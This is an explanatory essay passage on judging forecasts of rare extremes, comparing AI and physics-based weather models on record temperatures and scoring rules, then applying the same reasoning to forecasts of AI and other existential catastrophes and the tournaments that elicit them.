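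Another check selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, and HRES again did better. However, the check included only cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, so it left out any false alarm that HRES alone raised.

The main analysis judged HRES against the European Centre's own estimate of the weather, and the AI models against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which they had trained. This is standard practice, but it means the models were not tested on exactly the same records. When Zhang and colleagues judged operational versions of two AI models against the same data as HRES, HRES still had smaller errors on records.

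### Counting the false alarms

Zhang, Lerch and two other statisticians then wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, which compares HRES with the AI models Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora on the same cases. They used forecasts of up to ten days from 708 start times in 2022 and judged each model against the data that had supplied its starting conditions.

When only observed records over land counted, HRES generally had the smallest squared error for heat, cold and wind. The study also used a threshold-weighted squared error, which the meteorologist Robert Taggart proposed in 2022 for point forecasts. It counts every case but gives no penalty if both the forecast and the outcome fall short of a record. On this score, HRES did worst at longer lead times, and Aurora generally did best.

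The figures for heat records help to explain the reversal.

| Model | Observed records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast for each one observed | Share of weighted error from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 86% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 31% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 59% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 19% |

HRES missed the fewest heat records but forecast them about one and a half times as often as they occurred. Scoring only observed records therefore left out its false alarms, which were the largest source of its weighted error. However, HRES forecast cold and wind records at close to the right rate, and when the comparison included the oceans and Antarctica, it forecast only 0.36 heat records for each one observed, so it did not overforecast records in general.

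The weighted error is itself biased, because it penalises false alarms more than misses. If a model forecasts a temperature one degree above the record and the outcome is one degree below it, the penalty is 3. If the forecast is one degree below the record and the outcome is one degree above it, the penalty is 1. Ordinary squared error would be 4 in both cases. The asymmetry probably arises because the score, like ordinary squared error, is designed to reward forecasts of the mean of the possible outcomes, which is usually less extreme than a record. Developers often train AI models to minimise squared error, so the score arguably suits those models better than it suits HRES. It would be a poor guide for a city that considers a missed heatwave worse than a false alarm.

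The study also separated each model's information from its calibration by adjusting the forecasts to match what usually followed them, then measuring how well the adjusted forecasts distinguished between cases. All four models carried roughly the same information about records, although Pangu-Weather carried the least. They differed mainly in calibration, so the choice of score largely determined which kind of miscalibration was penalized most.

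*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* attributes the AI models' poor results on observed records to their training, which encourages forecasts near the middle of the possible outcomes. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, which can include a record. But this difference alone would not put HRES ahead. In the 2017 simulation, the perfect forecaster reported the mean and had a squared error of 2.12 on outcomes above 1.64. A forecaster who reported one random draw from the same distribution would predict extremes as often as they occurred, but would have an expected squared error of about 2.8 on those outcomes, because the randomness of the draw adds to the error.

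HRES must therefore have had some other advantage on the records. Forecasting too many heat records would help it with heat over land, but not with cold or wind. The reference data came from the same forecasting system as HRES, which may have favoured HRES. The AI models may also struggle with unprecedented weather, as Zhang and colleagues argued. A 2024 study by Leonardo Olivetti and Gabriele Messori gives that idea some support. They too scored only observed extremes, but they used the highest 5 per cent of heat and wind events instead of records, and found that AI models did slightly better than HRES.

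### Turning single values into probabilities

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the effect of training by turning each point forecast into a probabilistic one. For each model and place, they looked at which outcomes accompanied low and high forecasts, and chose the probability distributions that gave the best CRPS. The only restriction was that a higher forecast could not lead to a lower distribution. They then scored these probabilistic forecasts with the threshold-weighted CRPS.

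On forecasts for 2020, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of monthly record and lead time tested. A model can do well on this test even if its forecasts are always too mild, as long as its higher forecasts tend to accompany higher outcomes. A forecaster who knows that a model underestimates heatwaves could similarly treat a forecast just below the danger level as a warning.

The test measures only potential performance, however, because the correction used the same outcomes it was later scored on. The correction also could not be used as it stands to forecast new records, because its distributions contain only values that have already occurred and would give a new record zero probability. In the October comparison, which used different models and 2022 data, the same kind of test gave a more mixed result. HRES tended to do better at short lead times, while Aurora and GraphCast did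 better on cold records at longer lead times.

A more direct approach is to compare models that issue probabilities. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two such AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's ensemble on heat over land in 2022. The ensemble is a set of 50 runs of the Centre's physics-based model. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24 per cent better than the ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21 per cent better. Both also did better on the threshold-weighted CRPS. The AI models forecast records at about the right rate, while observed records were 1.48 times as common as the ensemble predicted.

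The comparison also included a statistically corrected version of the physics-based ensemble, and its results show how the forecaster's dilemma can affect probabilistic forecasts. Between 39 and 45 per cent of observed records were hotter than every run in the original ensemble. For the corrected version, the figure was 9 to 16 per cent, about as good as for the AI models. But this measure covers only records that happened, and the corrected ensemble forecast records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred. Its Brier score, which also penalises false alarms, was only 14 per cent better than the original's and much worse than either AI model's.

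The result also depends on which dataset defines the records. The European Centre's estimate of the weather contained 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference, the AI models lost much of their lead, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. By contrast, an older AI model trained on ERA5 beat the ensemble in 2020 when judged against ERA5, but not when judged against the European Centre's estimate.

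Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19 per cent better at 84 hours. WeatherGen's was 7 and 16 per cent better. This is good evidence that AI models can forecast record heat at least as well as the ensemble of that time. The comparison covers only one year and one variable, and does not test the cold and wind records on which HRES also led.

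## How should forecasts of rare catastrophes, including from AI, be judged?

Weather researchers can collect hundreds of thousands of record-breaking values in a year, while someone judging forecasts of a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe may have one case or none. Lerch and colleagues did not discuss AI, so applying their result to AI catastrophes is an inference, but the arithmetic is the same for any rare event.

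### Ten quiet years and a disaster

Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 50 per cent chance every year and another gives it 1 per cent, and the disaster first happens in the eleventh year. In that year alone, the first forecaster gave 50 times as much probability to what happened. This figure is a likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is the difference between their logarithmic scores for that year. But in each of the ten earlier years, the second forecaster gave a probability of 0.99 to there being no disaster and the first gave only 0.5, a ratio of 1.98 a year, or about 926 over the decade. Over all eleven years, the second forecaster is therefore ahead by about 18.5 to 1 (926 divided by 50).

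The 1 per cent forecast may still be too low. Someone who said 10 per cent every year would beat the 1 per cent forecaster by almost 4 to 1 on the same record, because one disaster in eleven years is some evidence of a higher risk. Wild exaggeration soon becomes clear from a full record, but it takes much longer to tell apart two forecasters who both gave low probabilities.

Suppose the true risk is 1 per cent a year, and compare a forecaster who says so with one who says 0.1 per cent. The expected gap between their logarithmic scores in a single year is

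0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014

A likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 needs a total gap of ln 20, or about 3, which takes about 210 years on average. Even then, there is a 12 per cent chance that all 210 years will be quiet, which would put the wrong forecaster ahead by nearly 7 to 1. The right forecaster reaches 20 to 1 only if at least three disasters happen in that time, which has about a 35 per cent chance.

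In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give a more extreme example. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but one forecaster never reports less than 1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the other, who reports the true probabilities, would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of a better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

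Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the gap between their scores comes from luck. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either score, and only about 1,000 of those would be about events with a true probability below 1 per cent. Evaluators might find 1,000 questions about minor rare events, but not about catastrophes.

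### When nobody is left to keep score

If people check forecasts only after a disaster, forecasters score best by reporting a 100 per cent chance of one. A catastrophe that left nobody to keep score would create the opposite incentive, because people could score only the quiet years. In the formula for the weighted Brier score, *w* is then 0 and the best report is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. This deduction from the formula does not show how forecasters actually behave. Short records also tend to favour complacency, but waiting longer would not help here, because nobody would be left to record the year that would correct the ranking.

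The problem affects only catastrophes that leave no one to score the forecasts. If an AI disaster killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors would probably look for people who had predicted it, and the ordinary forecaster's dilemma would return. The same forecaster could therefore gain by exaggerating the risk of a survivable disaster and by understating the risk of extinction.

### Scoring questions without answers

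In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. An organiser divides people with strong records into two teams, and each person predicts the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to look hard for the right answer, the best way to predict its median is to do the same. The score is available within days and doesn't depend on whether the catastrophe happens, so it avoids both kinds of selection.

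When forecasters are rewarded for agreeing, their answers depend heavily on what they expect of each other. Suppose three people must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they agree. They could all say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is stable, because nobody gains by changing theirs alone. But if they know that one of them always does the modelling, and they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, only 500 million is stable.

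Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 online participants, who answered ten questions about matters such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another (the reciprocal group) could win them for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments), and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. The median standardised error (lower is better) was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used several points from each person's range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

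The answers to those questions were known within a month, and forecasters had plenty of relevant data. Extinction is a harder case, because two teams that share a mistake will both score well. A forecaster who believes the risk is 5 per cent but expects the other team to say 0.5 per cent can expect the best score by reporting 0.5 per cent. Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong forecasting records have little reason to expect bias from one another, but nobody has a record on extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the published estimates from an earlier tournament now give everyone an easy number to copy.

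Reciprocal scoring can therefore reward effort on questions whose answers are not yet known, but it cannot show that the forecasts are right. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls it a "silver-standard" measure and recommends using it alongside questions with objective answers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups discussed their reasons for four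 months, but neither changed the other's views much.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

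| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

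Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple algorithm that assumed nothing would change. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen. A forecast of no change gets a perfect score on such questions, so the result is weak evidence of who would recognise a real danger.

The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. But the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With only 38 questions, the analysis could have missed a modest relationship, but the results give no good reason to prefer either side's estimate of extinction risk.

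Underestimating AI progress also does not show that someone underestimated AI danger. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people concerned about AI gave a 20 per cent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and sceptics gave 0.12 per cent. Yet the groups almost agreed about progress. The concerned group gave an 88 per cent chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the sceptics gave 90 per cent, according to Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

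The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their views closer together. They expected one of the best to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap. Ten years without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence for the sceptics. If the 20 per cent risk were spread evenly over the years to 2100, such a decade would be only about 1.03 times as likely under the sceptics' forecast as under the higher one.

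### Choosing the questions

The four outcomes in the table seem to show that domain experts are better at forecasting AI, but they are not the whole AI record, because the tournament's resolved questions included other measures of AI progress. Comparing forecasters on AI is fair if the evaluator chooses the topic in advance and counts every AI question, including those on which progress was slow. Choosing questions because their outcomes were startling produces a restricted score, which favours anyone who always predicts rapid progress.

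The averages in the table are also not a proper score. They measure the probability given to what happened, so someone who thinks an outcome is 60 per cent likely would expect to score best by reporting 100 per cent. An evaluator should instead compute Brier or logarithmic scores for all the AI questions.

Other evidence suggests that selection does not fully explain the underestimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt that tracked forecasts of AI test results from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests including MATH. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have made the same mistake every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would, by the end of the year, solve a Millennium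 Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. AI then solved one.

Alexander also links to a long list of failed AI forecasts, but a list of failures cannot show how often forecasters were right or too optimistic. Some experts he mentions doubt there is a systematic problem. Tournaments that fixed their questions in advance and reported every result provide stronger evidence.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

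A missed catastrophe can do far more harm than a false alarm, so average accuracy may be the wrong way to judge forecasts. The former options trader Nassim Taleb makes a version of this argument in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019), using the example of a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall, because a fall, though unlikely, could be very large. When the size of losses varies widely, a good record on yes/no questions does not guarantee good results.

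Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, set out the mathematics. Let *X* be the harm in a given period, such as the number of deaths, and *K* a threshold. The expected harm from outcomes above *K* is

*K* × P(*X* > *K*) + ∫ P(*X* > *x*) d*x*

where the integral runs from *K* upwards. Multiplying the probability by the harm at the threshold gives only the first term. For a thin-tailed distribution such as the normal, that is nearly enough when *K* is high. In many fat-tailed distributions, P(*X* > *x*) falls in proportion to *x*^(−α), and the full sum is α/(α − 1) times the first term if α is above 1. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of at least a million deaths. The first term is 10,000 expected deaths, but the total is 30,000 if α is 1.5 and 110,000 if α is 1.1.

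This is a good reason not to judge anyone on a single threshold. However, the integral is a sum of probabilities, one for each higher threshold, so a forecaster who gives probabilities for several thresholds supplies much of the missing information. The probabilities for the highest thresholds are hard to check, because scores cannot assess the far tail.

*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) defends forecasting tournaments against Taleb's criticism by arguing that forecasters should estimate probabilities as accurately as they can and policymakers should decide how many false alarms to accept. In a hypothetical example, policymakers who want to catch 84 per cent of real threats must accept false alarms in 50 per cent of harmless cases if they rely on superforecasters, and 67 per cent if they rely on ordinary forecasters.

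Tetlock and colleagues also argue that precaution depends on unstated probabilities, because without some way to dismiss far-fetched stories, anyone could block a technology by imagining a disaster. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, accept that "there are frivolous risk claims" and limit their argument to systemic risks that can multiply, as a contagious disease does. But this limit doesn't settle how improbable a systemic disaster must be before people can ignore it.

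Neither side can show a record of success in forecasting very rare events. Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods may improve forecasts less and less as events become rarer. They say their critics also argue that it may take centuries to learn who is well calibrated. Taleb, Richman and colleagues ask whether refining an estimate from 15 to 17 per cent would change any practical decision. Often it would not, but a tenfold difference in a small probability can matter a great deal.

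Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit a year and prevents a disaster that would cost 200. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, doing nothing costs an average of 2 units a year, so an honest forecast is enough to justify the precaution. People who relied on a forecast of 0.1 per cent would wrongly do nothing. A forecast of 50 per cent would do no harm here, but if the precaution cost 20 units a year, people who believed that forecast would spend 20 units a year to avoid an average loss of 2.

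The unequal harms of missed catastrophes and false alarms should therefore be weighed in the decision, where people can see and dispute them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock take this view in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They would rather educate policymakers who ignore every risk below 1 per cent than distort the forecasts. They recommend the logarithmic score for existential risks because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens.

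Narayanan and Kapoor object that this penalty encourages uncertain forecasters to report the high end of their range. But the logarithmic score is proper, so someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1 per cent gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.55 per cent.

### Judging a warning or a dismissal

Anyone judging a person who warned of AI danger or dismissed it should first find out what that person forecast. "AI could be catastrophic" and "the fears are hype" give no probability, event or date, so they are compatible with almost any outcome. The exact wording matters too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that different question wordings can shift median estimates of advanced AI's arrival date by decades.

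The next step is to collect the person's other forecasts on the subject, including the forgotten ones, and compare them with other people's forecasts on the same questions. One spectacular success is weak evidence of skill, since Denrell and Fang found that people who predict extremes correctly may be worse forecasters overall. One spectacular failure is also weak evidence that someone forecasts badly. A superforecaster who gave Olympiad gold a 2.3 per cent chance made a poor forecast on that question, but about one in 43 events with that probability should happen.

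Forecasters can build a track record fairly quickly by predicting AI progress over the next six to 24 months, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on such questions. These tournaments test whether someone understands how fast AI is improving, but they don't directly test whether that person is right about extinction, so long-term forecasts still need reasons that others can examine.

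Warnings need extra care because they can change what happens. If a government acts on a warning and prevents a disaster, the warning may look like a false alarm. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo give the example of Anthony Fauci, a US government scientist, who warned in June 2020 that COVID-19 infections could reach 100,000 a day. They read this as a statement of what could happen if people did not act. An evaluator should therefore ask what the forecaster expected with and without precautions, and whether anyone took them. This does not excuse every failed warning, because someone who predicted disaster regardless of what people did cannot credit the precautions if the disaster does not happen.

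After an AI disaster, someone who had given it a 1 per cent chance would probably seem to have dismissed the danger. It would be fairer to look at all the other events they gave a 1 per cent chance and check whether about one in a hundred happened.
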